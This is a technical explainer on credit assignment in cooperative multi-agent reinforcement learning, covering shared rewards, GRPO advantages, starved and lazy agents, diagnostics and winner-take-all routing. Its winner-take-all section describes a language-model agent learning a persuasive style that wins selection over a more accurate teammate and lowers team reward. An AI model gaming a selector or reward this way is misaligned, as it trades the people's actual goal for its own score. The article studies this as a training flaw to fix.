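# Reward-starved agents in cooperative learning: how credit assignment fails, what it does to training, and how to repair it

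## Team rewards and what each agent learns from them

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs to do one job together. Each program, called an agent, tries actions, and training raises the probability of the actions that preceded good results. The agents can be small neural networks that control robots or video game characters, or large language models that plan, write and check a piece of work together. Often the trainer can score only the joint result, so every agent receives the same number, the team reward.

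The team reward is a single number that does not show which agents earned it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, and each of its actions, contributed. When credit is assigned poorly, an agent can go through thousands of updates and learn almost nothing about its own behaviour. Such an agent is reward-starved. It may stop contributing, or its behaviour may change erratically and disrupt the learning of teammates that were doing well.

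### Two robots and one score

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) released a simulated warehouse in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. Each robot sees only the 3×3 patch of floor around it. It can move forward, turn left or right, and load or unload a shelf. The robots are rewarded only when one of them carries a requested shelf to a workstation, and they all receive the reward equally.

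Suppose each delivery earns every robot on the team a reward of 1. If robot A delivers a shelf while robot B turns on the spot in a corner, both get 1. They also both get 1 if B backs out of the only aisle A can use and A then makes the delivery, although B helped only in this second case. An agent's contribution is the difference its action makes to the expected team reward, compared with a stated alternative such as staying put.

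Designers sometimes avoid the problem by giving agents different rewards. A version of the warehouse in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 0.5 to the robot that makes a delivery and 0.125 to its partner, expressly to simplify credit assignment. This helps when the programmer can identify which agent did the work. But a partner that cleared the aisle gets the same 0.125 as one that did nothing.

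The standard formal description has the same parts, and *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sets it out in full. At each step, every agent picks an action using only what it has observed. The actions together change the world, each agent gets a new observation, and the team gets one joint reward. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its history of observations and actions into a probability for each possible next action. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, often discounted so that later ones count less. The goal of training is to find the policies with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the agents' choices and in the world. A value function gives the expected return from a particular situation. It is high when a robot stands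 beside the workstation with the right shelf, and low when both robots are empty and far away.

Because policies assign probabilities to actions, agents sometimes take actions they do not yet favour. This is exploration, and without it they would never find a first delivery. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a robot acting at random becomes less likely to bring a correct shelf as the floor gets larger and fewer shelves are requested. Exploration also makes learning harder for the rest of the team. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) observes that learning agents struggle to tell a teammate's exploration from random events in the environment.

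Trainers can ease some of this by using information that the robots will later lack. A simulator can show them the whole floor and every robot's observations and moves. The most common arrangement, according to Amato, is to use all of this during training and then have each agent act alone on its own observations. Typically the extra information goes into a critic, a second network that estimates the value function, and not into the policies. The critic can use any of it because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the critic plays no part once the agents are at work.

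### The update for one agent

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy after each batch of experience. For agent i, with parameters θᵢ, the adjustment is

change in θᵢ ∝ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) × (R − b)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done, aᵢ is the action it took, and πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability its policy gave that action. The gradient, ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make that action more likely. R is the return the team collected from then on. The baseline, b, is a reference value, typically an estimate of the team's average return from that position. The update makes the action more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b.

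In the simplest team methods, R − b is the same for every agent, including those that did nothing useful, and only the gradient is specific to agent i. Agent i can therefore learn about its own actions only from a pattern across many episodes, in which the team does slightly better when the agent acts one way than when it acts another.

Subtracting a baseline from the return makes the updates vary much less without changing their average. Suppose a robot's policy has a single parameter, and the robot goes forward with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. In the usual logistic form of such a policy, the gradient is +0.2 when it goes forward and −0.8 when it waits. If the team collects 10 after "forward" and 9 after "wait", the update without a baseline is +2.0 four times in five and −7.2 the fifth time, which averages +0.16. With a baseline of 9.8, the mean return, the updates become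 +0.04 and +0.64, and their average, weighted by the same probabilities, is still +0.16.

This works because the gradient averages to zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0), so any fixed multiple of it does too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) gives the general derivation. Multiplying ∇ log π by the probability π of each action gives ∇π. The sum of ∇π over all actions is the gradient of the total probability, which is 0 because the total is always 1.

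The argument requires that b not depend on agent i's own action. It may depend on the teammates' actions, as Du and colleagues note, and several remedies for starvation use such baselines. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, state the exact condition: given the history the agents share, knowing agent i's action must not change the expected baseline. Two robots that move at the same moment satisfy this condition, but it fails when one language model writes a plan and a second reads it, because the second model's text depends on the first's. A baseline for the planner therefore cannot safely use the second model's text.

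The advantage is how much better an outcome was than the baseline. Using the critic's estimate of the team's value as the baseline removes the noise that comes from easy and hard starting positions, but does little to isolate agent i's contribution. Du and colleagues point out that this usual choice considers only the global reward, and so assigns credit to individual agents poorly.

### GRPO: other attempts as the baseline

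For a large language model a critic is expensive, since it is normally another model of comparable size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, to avoid it. The method samples several attempts at the same problem, scores them, and computes for each

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. This extends directly to teams. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes scoring joint attempts and using the same normalised advantage in every agent's update. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for decentralised teams, trains this way with groups of eight, so every decision in an attempt, good or bad, gets the same advantage.

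Suppose a planner and a solver make four attempts at a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

| Attempt | Planner | Solver | R | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound plan | careful work | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | sound plan | arithmetic slip | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | flawed plan | careful work | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | flawed plan | arithmetic slip | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Attempt 2 makes a sound plan less likely, and attempt 3 makes careful work less likely. Over the whole group, the correct updates outweigh these mistakes. The planner's advantages total +1.15 for sound plans and −1.15 for flawed ones, and the solver's total +1.15 for careful work and −1.15 for careless work. But the example contains every combination exactly once, and four real attempts rarely will. If all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and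 neither agent would have learned anything.

GRPO differs from the plain policy gradient in two ways. First, the mean includes each attempt's own reward, so the baseline is not quite independent of the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows that averaging only the other attempts' rewards removes this dependence, and that the change just multiplies R − mean by a constant (4/3 in a group of four). Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which matters more because the divisor changes from problem to problem. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone success gets an advantage of about 7.9, while a success on a problem that half the attempts solved gets 1. The textbook treats this as a bias towards problems that nearly all attempts solve or nearly all fail, but notes that a rare success on a hard problem may deserve the extra weight.

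A common advantage is crude, but it can be enough. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one collective advantage, without estimating any agent's contribution. The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 steps. All the agents in that system share the same weights, so an update based on one agent's actions also changes the others. This probably helps, and agents with separate networks don't get that benefit.

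### Credit over time and credit across agents

Suppose robot A completes a delivery at step 200. Working out which of its 200 moves mattered is a problem of credit over time, and it would arise even if A were alone in the warehouse. Working out whether robot B's moves mattered is a problem of credit across agents, which would arise even in a task that lasted a single step. *LangMARL* (2026) defines this second problem as turning the one shared reward into a separate learning signal for each agent. Some methods calculate those signals from a formula. Others, known as value decomposition, train a network to express the team's expected reward in terms of one value per agent.

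Solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. In a simulated battle, for example, a team may learn only at the end whether it won. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a learned reward can spread that outcome over the preceding steps and still give every agent the same signal. Conversely, dividing the final reward fairly between A and B would not show A which of its turns was a detour.

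### Three forms of starvation

An agent is starved when, over many updates, its learning signal carries too little information about its own actions for it to improve. A few uninformative batches are normal and don't show that an agent is starved. Small average updates don't prove it either, because an agent that already acts well also gets them.

Sometimes an agent receives no learning signal for its contribution. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tested a cooking game in which only one agent, the supplier, can provide ingredients. When both agents shared the credit for intermediate steps, they learned to cooperate. When the same credit went only to the chef who performed the step, the supplier mostly stopped providing ingredients. Usable ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode in one of the two versions tested, and the team's return dropped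 to 0.4 in both. The supplier had become what the field calls a lazy agent, one that does little while its teammates do the task, although here the teammate could not do the task alone.

More often, an agent does receive a signal, but noise obscures it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that a shared reward moves each agent in the right direction on average, but each update also includes random variation from every other agent's results. If ten robots' results vary independently and by equal amounts, nine tenths of the variance in the team reward is unrelated to any given robot. Estimating that robot's effect as clearly as if it worked alone then takes roughly ten times as many episodes. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, nine language-model agents learned faster from a signal based on how the system would have done without the agent than from the shared reward, but with three agents, training showed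 no clear difference.

An agent can also receive plenty of reward signal and still learn behaviour that hurts the team. In a winner-take-all scheme, a selector picks one agent's answer, and only that agent gets the reward. Suppose there are two agents, and agent 1 is right half the time while agent 2 is right 90% of the time. If agent 1 learns a more persuasive style that raises its chance of selection from 20% to 80%, its own expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.40, but the team's falls from 0.82 to 0.58.

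An agent can learn from a reward signal that is buried in noise but correct on average, though it needs a lot of data. If the signal is misdirected, more data only makes the agent learn the wrong behavior more reliably.

Sparse reward alone is a different problem from starvation. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the warehouse task as requiring a specific sequence of actions at the right time, without immediate feedback. Until some robot completes that sequence, every episode scores 0 and none of the robots gets a learning signal. No method of dividing credit can help, because there is no reward to divide; the robots need better exploration or rewards for intermediate steps. Starvation is the more likely explanation when the team's score varies between episodes and an agent with room to improve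 still doesn't. The two problems can also occur together. If deliveries are rare, few episodes contain any information, and a robot whose signal is already faint will take far longer to learn from it.

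## How to tell whether an agent is starved

A team's score can keep rising while one of its agents learns nothing, because the other agents can raise it on their own. Finding a starved agent therefore requires measuring each agent separately. The five checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Counting actions and comparing rewards require only the training logs. Measuring gradients requires extra computation at a checkpoint (a saved copy of the networks). Resampling an agent's actions or replacing the agent requires new episodes.

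### Count what the agent does

The first things to check are how often each agent acts and which actions it picks. In a team of language models, this means counting how often the system calls each model and how much that model writes. An agent that acts in 2% of attempts gets few useful updates, even if its signal is good.

Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, studied agents in the simulated warehouse and in a foraging game where some food takes several agents to collect. They tracked how often each agent took each action, how much its policy changed, and its policy entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and near zero when it almost always picks the same one.

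Their results also show that these numbers are easy to misread. The best warehouse policies relied heavily on a single action, so a lopsided action count can be a sign of skill. In one run of the foraging game, agents trained with a common algorithm seemed to get stuck in a poor strategy early, for over a million steps. Low entropy and small policy changes don't distinguish an agent that has mastered its job from one that is stuck.

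### Count the groups with nothing to learn from

Agents learn nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt earns the same reward. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the team's probability of solving the problem and G is the number of attempts in the group. For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 and 85% when p is 0.02. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instead measures the fraction of problems whose attempts earn different rewards.

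*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that training checkpoints performed worse when every attempt failed on a larger share of problems (r = −0.86). Some of that correlation is inevitable because a weaker model fails more problems, so it doesn't show how much these all-failed groups of attempts harmed training.

With a shared reward, this count is the same for all agents that took part in every attempt, so a high count is a sign of problems that are too hard or too easy, not of one starved agent. A count for a single agent should include only groups in which the agent acted and its actions varied between attempts. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if a planner wrote the same plan in all eight attempts, its eight updates cancel exactly, even when the rewards differed.

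### Compare the gradient's signal with its noise

Freeze all the policies at a checkpoint, collect several batches, and compute the agent's gradient on each. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, define the signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = length of the mean gradient / √(sum of the variances of its components)

The ratio is high when the batches agree on a direction, and near zero when they mostly cancel out.

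The size of the gradient alone is misleading because noise also makes gradients large. Pernot and Retault studied a single agent that takes many turns and applies the same advantage to all of them, as GRPO does. They proved that turns with no effect on the result add variance to the gradient but nothing to its average. An agent with many routine turns can therefore have large gradients and learn slowly. The penalty that many trainers use to keep a language model close to its starting point also produces a gradient. *ExTra* (2026) points out that this penalty is all that remains of the update when all the rewards in a group are equal. It is best to leave the penalty out when computing the ratio.

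No fixed threshold separates healthy agents from starved ones. Ben-Gal and Tong measured updates at three checkpoints in each of three shared-reward runs, and the squared length of the mean update was under 0.1% of the average squared length of a single update, a ratio of about 0.03 or less in length. Averaging over n independent samples multiplies this ratio by √n, so it also depends on the batch size. The ratio is useful for comparing agents at the same checkpoint and batch size, or the same agent across checkpoints.

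A small number of batches also inflates the ratio. The average of ten random gradients is not exactly zero, so the ratio comes out at about 1/√10, or 0.32, when its true value is 0. One can avoid this by splitting the batches in two, averaging each half, and checking whether the two averages point the same way. *CAST* (2026), which studies how to divide credit among the words of one model's answer, did something similar with 32 answers in one part and 16 in the other. It used only the gradient of the model's output layer to save memory. Its signal-to-noise figure is the square of the one above, so the two are not directly comparable.

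A high ratio means the updates are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong, as when an agent is learning to get chosen by a winner-take-all selector.

Differences in the ratio can also exaggerate differences in learning speed. Pernot and Retault built a toy task in which only one turn in 51 mattered. Giving each turn its own advantage, calculated exactly, raised the ratio 17-fold. But in training, where they had to estimate those advantages, this only halved the number of steps needed.

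### Resample one agent's action

One test is to return to a saved situation, have the agent choose again several times while its teammates stay fixed, and see whether the reward changes. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by comparing the distribution of returns when the agent's action is known with the distribution when only the situation is known. If the two are always identical, the agent's actions carry no information about the reward, so the agent can't learn from it.

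What should stay fixed depends on the team. For robots that move simultaneously, hold the teammates' actions constant for that step and then let everyone continue as usual. *MAGIC* (2026) makes its comparisons from the same state with the same teammates' actions. But a planner affects the answer only through what the solver writes next. If the solver's text stayed frozen, every plan would appear useless. In this case, hold the solver's policy constant and let it respond to each new plan. (Masking a model's attention to a teammate's message is another way to measure influence, covered later with agents that take turns.)

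The same action can lead to different rewards by luck, so each action needs several continuations. If the team succeeds about half the time, it takes roughly 800 continuations per action to distinguish a difference of 5 percentage points in success rate from chance. It is more practical to run a few continuations in each of many situations and average the results.

A test for starvation should record whether the reward goes up or down, because an agent's influence can do harm. *MAGIC* describes a predator-prey game in which one agent strongly alters a teammate's route and makes the capture less likely. The most useful number is the agent's room for improvement, which is how much the team gains when the agent's best sampled action replaces its usual one. Scoring that action again with fresh continuations gives a more reliable estimate, since the highest of eight noisy scores is probably partly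 luck.

If the agent's policy has narrowed to one action, resampling just produces that action again, so it helps to also try random actions or actions from an earlier checkpoint.

### Replace the agent

Replacing the agent's actions with a default, such as standing still, measures its total contribution. Replacing the agent with a copy from before training measures what training has added. These measurements can differ a lot for language models, which may be competent before training.

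Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) automated the default-action version in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*. At every step they copied the simulator, made one agent do nothing in the copy, and subtracted the resulting reward from the real one. When they gave three foragers fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, the average differences ranked them correctly. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. By comparison, it took about two hours to compute the Shapley value for one step with 20 agents, because it averages an agent's added value over every order in which the team could be assembled.

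Their method has two limitations. As they note, an agent that does nothing still takes up space and can block others. The method also compares rewards only at the step where the action changes, so a robot that backed out of an aisle ten steps before a delivery gets no credit for helping. Running whole episodes with the replacement would capture that help.

In a team of language models, removing an agent can break the system, for example when that agent assigns everyone else's work. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared removing an agent with replacing its model, which keeps the role in place. As a shortcut, they also had a language model predict how the team would do without an agent. On a Minecraft planning task, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the real team failed. Removing an agent can also help.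 On a benchmark of office tasks, taking out one agent raised success by 3.5 points.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. A planner writes a plan and a solver follows it, calling a checker only when unsure. The team solves 60% of its problems.

| Check | Planner | Solver | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the agent acts | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Groups with differing rewards, among those where it acted | 70% | 70% | 66% |
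| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Team success with its worst and best resampled output | 45%, 75% | 50%, 68% | 59%, 61% |
| Team success with an untrained copy | 60% | 35% | 48% |
| Team success with a blank message instead | 52% | 0% | 46% |

The planner is starved. Its plans matter, since the best one raises success by 15 points, but an untrained planner does just as well as the trained one. The reward isn't too sparse, because 70% of groups contain differences to learn from. The planner's ratio is about 13 times lower than the solver's, so it would need roughly 180 times as much data to estimate its update direction as precisely. A likely cause is the solver's randomness. This can be tested by having the solver try each plan several times, using the average result as the plan's reward, and computing the ratio again. If the ratio rises sharply, randomness in the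 solver's results was hiding differences in plan quality.

The solver is learning well. Training has added 25 points, its gradient is fairly consistent, and it still has room to improve.

The checker has probably finished learning, although it looks starved from its gradient alone. Its ratio is low partly because it acts in only 30% of attempts; if it acted in all of them, the ratio would be about 0.09. The team scores 12 points lower with an untrained checker, so the checker has clearly learned something, and resampling finds almost nothing better. It would still be worth trying some outputs from a different model, since the checker's own may have become too similar to reveal a better option.

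### Redundant, idle or finished

A redundant agent can be removed without hurting the team's performance because a teammate covers for it. If performance holds when either agent is removed but drops sharply when both are, they duplicate each other. Lu and colleagues had such a pair in their office tasks, two agents with the same customer-records and email role, and adding the second brought no gain. Removing agents one at a time gave most of that team a score near zero, while Shapley values reflected what they contributed to smaller teams. Better credit assignment won't make a redundant agent useful, so it needs a different job or can be removed.

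Some roles call for long periods of inactivity. In one StarCraft battle that Mahjoub and colleagues analysed, the best strategy requires some marines to die early, after which they contribute nothing, so a low average contribution is correct for them. Researchers can check whether an agent is rightly idle by making it act when it would normally wait. If the team does no better, waiting was the right choice.

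A starved agent has better actions available but isn't moving towards them, whereas an agent that has finished learning would lower its team's reward by acting differently. Comparing an agent with its old checkpoints also helps, because one that has finished learning should be clearly better than its earlier versions.

### Causality detection and lazy agents

In 2023, Pina, De Silva and Artaud tried to detect lazy agents during training and withhold their reward. They started from Granger causality, a statistical idea from economics in which one series of events "causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's future. They tested whether an agent's observations helped to predict the team reward. If they did, the agent received the reward as usual; otherwise it received 0.

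*Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) uses a test written by hand for each game to decide which agents get credit for a team reward. In one game, four robots had to carry boxes to a station, two robots to a box. A robot got credit only if it was holding a box when the reward arrived or just before. Over six runs, teams trained with this rule earned much more than teams whose robots learned independently from the full team reward. In a sample episode, one of the robots trained without the rule carried almost no boxes, while the robots trained with it shared the work about equally.

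*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) extended the tests to hunting, tree-cutting and StarCraft battles, with three to five agents. The rule matched or beat ordinary independent learning in all of them. In the tree-cutting game it learned more slowly than QMIX, a value-decomposition method, but eventually performed as well. All the methods used the same learning rate, so some of the differences may be due to tuning.

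These rules detect whether an agent was nearby more than whether it caused the reward. In the hunting game, an agent got credit if it could see a prey just before the capture, whether or not it helped. A robot that cleared an aisle for a teammate would get no credit under the box-carrying rule.

Pina and colleagues also trained a network to do the detection. Its output matched the handwritten rules in 67% of cases in tree-cutting, 68% in hunting, and 87% and 95% in the two StarCraft battles. Since the rules were the standard, these figures don't show how often the network identified real causes. Most of its errors gave an agent credit when the rules would not have. *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a short account of the same work, argues that such errors do little harm because they leave the agent with the ordinary team reward.

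In a battle of five units against one enemy, only two of the ordinary learners fired, while all five fired with the learned detector. The three that didn't fire may not have been a problem, since Pina and colleagues acknowledge that the easier versions of their games may not need every agent. They argue that active agents would be more useful if moved to a harder task, but they did not test this.

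Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on a larger team since. In *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference*, Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025) described causal methods for teams as mostly unexplored and warned that the search for causal relations scales poorly as variables are added. More recent methods take a different approach. *CARGO* (2026), designed for cooperative driving, estimates how one vehicle's action changes another's next move and whether that move helps the team, which is closer to resampling an action than to Pina and colleagues' rule.

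### Test the repair

The test of a repair that takes the least compute is to compare the agent's signal-to-noise ratio under the old and new learning signals, computed on the same attempts at the same checkpoint. This requires no training. Ben-Gal and Tong compared signals this way, using the same 256 prompts at every checkpoint. If the ratio doesn't improve, the repair probably isn't reducing the noise. If it does, the next step is to train with the new signal and repeat all five checks, since a more consistent signal may still be wrong.

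Training runs vary by chance, so the original and repaired versions each need several runs with different random seeds. Suppose a repair raises the average score from 60 to 64, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the gain could easily be luck. With 20 runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Mahjoub and colleagues used ten runs for their main comparisons.

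Each method also needs its own learning-rate sweep. A repair often changes the size of the advantages, and with plain gradient steps, doubling every advantage has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so the repaired version might win only because the original was learning too slowly. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* found that earlier comparisons of ways to select training problems appeared to use one learning rate for every method. Each method should be tried at the same number of learning rates, and the final comparison should use the best rate for each, on new seeds.

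Some repairs need extra attempts to estimate each agent's contribution, and those attempts should count towards the budget. *COSAC* (2026) tested its method on a simple task where the exact contributions were known. It first measured the accuracy of its credit estimates, then compared how well different methods learned with the same number of reward evaluations. With ten agents, COSAC's average shortfall from the best possible reward was 0.102, against 0.125 for a multi-agent version of GRPO.

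The last check is to compare the repaired team with a single agent that gets the same total compute for training and answering, because every agent in a team can be learning while the team does no better than one model working alone. *MASTraceBench* (2026) calls the difference between a team's score and a single agent's the collaboration gain. It also compares the team's final answer with the best first proposal from any member. If three agents' first proposals score 100%, 33% and 33%, discussion might raise the weaker two to 67% and still produce a final answer worse than the best first proposal.

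## Whether to reward every agent or only the one whose work was used

The easiest thing to change in a starved agent's training is who receives the reward. The trainer can give the team reward to every agent, or only to the agent whose work the team used. Rewarding every agent moves each one in the right direction on average, but the noise grows with the size of the team. Rewarding only the agent whose work was used is often less noisy, but it can train agents to get their work chosen even when this hurts the team.

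### How noise grows with the team

Suppose each of n agents picks 0 or 1 with probability one half, and the team reward R is the sum of the picks. Every agent should learn to pick 1. With the logistic policy used earlier, agent i's gradient is +½ when it picks 1 and −½ when it picks 0, which is aᵢ − ½. The average team reward is n/2. With that as the baseline, the agent's update is

(aᵢ − ½)(R − n/2) = (aᵢ − ½)² + (aᵢ − ½) × Σ(aⱼ − ½), summing over the teammates j

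The squared term is always ¼, and it is the agent's own contribution. The other term comes from the teammates. It averages zero because the picks are independent, and its variance is ¼ × (n − 1)/4 = (n − 1)/16. The update therefore has a mean of ¼ and a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/4, so

signal / noise = 1/√(n − 1)

The ratio is 1 for two agents, 1/3 for ten and 1/10 for 101. The agent needs 4(n − 1) episodes for its average update to be two standard errors above zero. That is 36 episodes in a team of ten and 400 in a team of 101.

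Rescaling the reward doesn't help. If the team reward were the average pick instead of the sum, the mean and the standard deviation would both shrink by a factor of n, so their ratio would stay the same. The baseline helps, since without it the standard deviation for ten agents would be 2.6 instead of 0.75. But no constant baseline can remove the part that comes from the teammates, which shrinks only as their picks become more consistent. If nine teammates each pick 1 nine times in ten, the remaining agent's ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.56.

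Noise also limits the learning rate. Ben-Gal and Tong use the standard result that a plain gradient step improves the expected reward if the learning rate is below a limit proportional to the squared mean update divided by the mean squared update. In the 0/1 game this ratio is 1/n, so an agent in a team of ten can safely use only a tenth of the learning rate it could use alone.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version. They compared two updates for the same agent. One uses the value of the actions the whole team actually took, and the other uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates might have done. The variance of the whole-team update exceeds the other's by at most

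(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

B is the greatest length of the agent's gradient, ε is the most that any one agent's action can change the expected return compared with its average action, and γ is the discount factor. The 0/1 game lasts one step, so γ is 0, and ε and B are both ½. The bound is then (n − 1)/16, which equals the extra variance in the game. Most teams should have less extra variance than the bound, because it assumes that every teammate's action always matters as much as it can. The proof also assumes that the critics are exact.

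Kuba and colleagues then showed that a better baseline removes n from the bound. This baseline holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages the expected return over the actions agent i might have taken. In the 0/1 game it equals the teammates' total plus ½, so every update is ¼, with no noise.

In more complicated problems, the agent's own exploration still adds noise, and the ordinary average isn't quite the best baseline. The baseline that gives the lowest variance weights each action's value by the action's probability times its squared gradient length. Kuba and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, where the actions are worth 2, 1 and 100. The ordinary average is 11.7. Rare actions have longer gradients, so the best baseline gives them more weight and is about 43.7. Using it lowers the variance from 1,015 to 673.

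They added this baseline to a multi-agent version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move a policy. In one StarCraft battle, the standard deviation of the gradient's length fell by two thirds. When six agents jointly controlled a simulated running robot, it fell by only 9%.

### What winner-take-all reward trains for

Ben-Gal and Tong study teams in which several language models answer the same question, a router deploys one of the answers, and the trainer grades only that one. Under winner-take-all reward, only the model that wrote that answer gets the grade.

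The smallest example has two agents and a router that deploys agent 1's answer 80% of the time. Agent 1's contribution is the expected reward with both agents present minus the expected reward if agent 1 were removed and agent 2's answer were always deployed. The displaced reward is the reward agent 2 loses because agent 1 is present.

| Correct answers | Team reward | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Displaced reward |
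|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Each winner-take-all payment is the sum of the last two columns. Agent 1 therefore earns 0.8 even when agent 2 is also right and the team would have done just as well without agent 1.

The proof that this biases learning is short. Let Uᵢ be the expected reward agent i collects under winner-take-all. Exactly one agent collects each reward, so the team's expected reward J is the sum of all the U's. Agent i's average update follows the gradient of Uᵢ, when it should follow the gradient of J. The bias is the difference:

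∇Uᵢ − ∇J = −∇(the sum of the other agents' U's)

Anything agent i does to lower its competitors' earnings therefore counts in its favour. In the earlier example, when one agent learned a more persuasive style, its more accurate competitor's expected reward fell from 0.72 to 0.18. The persuasive agent's updates did not reflect that loss.

Even a selector that always finds a correct answer when there is one doesn't fully solve this. Suppose it breaks ties at random, and agent 2 solves every algebra problem but no geometry problems. If agent 1 learns algebra, it gets half the algebra rewards, but the team's total reward stays the same. If it learns geometry, it gets all the geometry rewards, and the team's total rises by that amount. So when algebra problems are more than twice as common as geometry problems, winner-take-all rewards agent 1 more for learning algebra, which the team can already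 do, than for learning geometry.

The bias disappears when an agent's output can't affect who gets selected, for example when the router picks at random or assigns each problem by topic before anyone answers. Winner-take-all can then be the better signal. Consider a version of the 0/1 game in which the reward is the pick of one randomly chosen agent. If every agent receives that reward minus ½, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√(n² − 1), because most updates depend only on someone else's pick. If only the chosen agent receives it, the average update is the same but the ratio is 1/√(n − 1). With nine agents, the ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.35, so an agent needs a tenth as many episodes.

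It is less certain how much the bias matters in practice. Ben-Gal and Tong built eight small routed systems in which they could calculate every expected reward exactly. Each had three agents, three possible answers per agent and a router that favoured some answers over others. In all eight, final performance was lower with winner-take-all than with team reward. On a scale from 0 (starting performance) to 1 (best possible), winner-take-all averaged 0.85 and team reward 0.99. When they set the learning rate so low that neither method had time to converge, both reached about 0.79, so the problem could go unnoticed in a short training run. They also predicted that the bias would show up in the measured updates of real language models, but the measurements were too noisy to tell.

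### Baselines that read teammates' answers

A contribution signal is a compromise between these schemes. It gives every agent the team reward minus a baseline that reflects what the rest of the team would have achieved. The baseline can depend on the teammates' outputs without changing the average update, provided it meets the condition given earlier that knowing the agent's own output must not change the expected baseline. An inaccurate baseline only adds noise. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that even an untrained critic leaves the average update correct, as long as its input excludes the agent's own answer.

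This condition is easy to break by accident. Trainers often sample several answers from each agent to the same problem and subtract the average signal of the other attempts. A baseline can then bias the update if it depends on the agent's answers in those other attempts, even if it doesn't depend on the answer in the current one. Ben-Gal and Tong calculated this bias exactly for 40 small systems and found that its median size was 17% of the length of the correct gradient.

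The trainer also has to choose what "the rest of the team" means. One option is to delete the agent and let the router choose among the remaining answers. The other is to keep the agent but average over the answers its current policy might have given. Deleting an agent makes sense for a pool of competing solvers, but a pipeline may not run without its planner, so there the averaging version is the practical choice. The two can give different contributions for the same answer, and a contribution can also depend on who else is present. If two agents are worthless alone and earn 1 together, each contributes 0 when it works alone and 1 when it joins the other. (Difference rewards and Shapley values, which turn such comparisons into a score for each agent, come later.)

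Since every valid contribution signal has the same average update, it can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong divide the variance of an agent's update into three parts:

variance = irreducible part + baseline mismatch + signal noise

The irreducible part would remain even with the best baseline and no randomness after the agents have acted. Baseline mismatch is the squared distance between the baseline in use and the best one, weighted by the squared length of the agent's gradient. Signal noise is the randomness that remains once the agents' outputs are fixed, such as the router's draw, the behaviour of later agents, and errors in estimating the contribution. It is weighted the same way.

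In the original 0/1 game, the irreducible part and the signal noise are both zero, so all the variance comes from baseline mismatch. For the starved planner in the earlier worked example, the likely cause was the solver's randomness, which is signal noise that a better baseline for the planner wouldn't remove.

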